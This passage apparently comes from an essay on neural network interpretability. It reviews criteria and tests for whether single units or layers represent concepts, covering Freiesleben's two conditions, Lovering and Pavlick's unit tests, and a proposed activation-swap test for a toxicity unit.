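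Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that researchers have been too quick to say that single units represent concepts. He holds that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present, and if removing or manipulating the unit removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. Finding the images that most activate a unit, or measuring how well its activation overlaps with labelled objects, addresses only the first condition.

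Freiesleben finds the evidence weak even there. In one influential study of image networks, the best examples overlapped the labelled regions by about 30%, and an overlap of 4% was enough to count as a match. Up to 37 units matched "airplane" in a single network. In a follow-up, removing units lowered accuracy on individual classes by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm.

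That inference doesn't follow, because 37 units that can substitute for each other might each have a small effect but a very large one together. But his main point, that meeting the first condition doesn't guarantee meeting the second, still holds. He ends by saying that a network whose units met both conditions would convince him.

Controlled inputs and interventions can together provide that evidence. The LSTM's number units 776 and 988 come close to meeting this standard because they passed both kinds of test. The core neurons that Ahmad and colleagues identified also distinguish matched statements and strongly affect the model's verdict. However, the researchers created each false statement by replacing the true fact with another of the same type, and the true fact probably appeared with that subject more often in the model's training data. A neuron that tracks familiarity could therefore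 pass both tests. Testing obscure truths and popular misconceptions would help separate familiarity from truth.

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned similar requirements into tests for whole layers. They generated images from three layouts, three shapes and two kinds of outline so that they could build minimal pairs. The tests require that removing a concept from a layer leave the other concepts readable, and reduce the network to guessing only where a label depends on the removed concept. The networks passed the tests for responding to the right visual properties and for having separately removable concepts, but did not clearly pass the causal test of how removal affects labelling. The removal method may be partly responsible, because it deleted only the most prominent linear direction for each concept.

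To test a possible toxicity unit, researchers could combine the two kinds of evidence by swapping the unit's activations between matched comments. One set of pairs would differ only in toxicity and the other only in topic. If the unit tracks toxicity and the network uses it, swaps in the first set should move the toxicity score towards the partner's score, while swaps in the second should leave it unchanged. Swapping the topic unit described above would leave the score unchanged in the first set and change it by 1 in the second.
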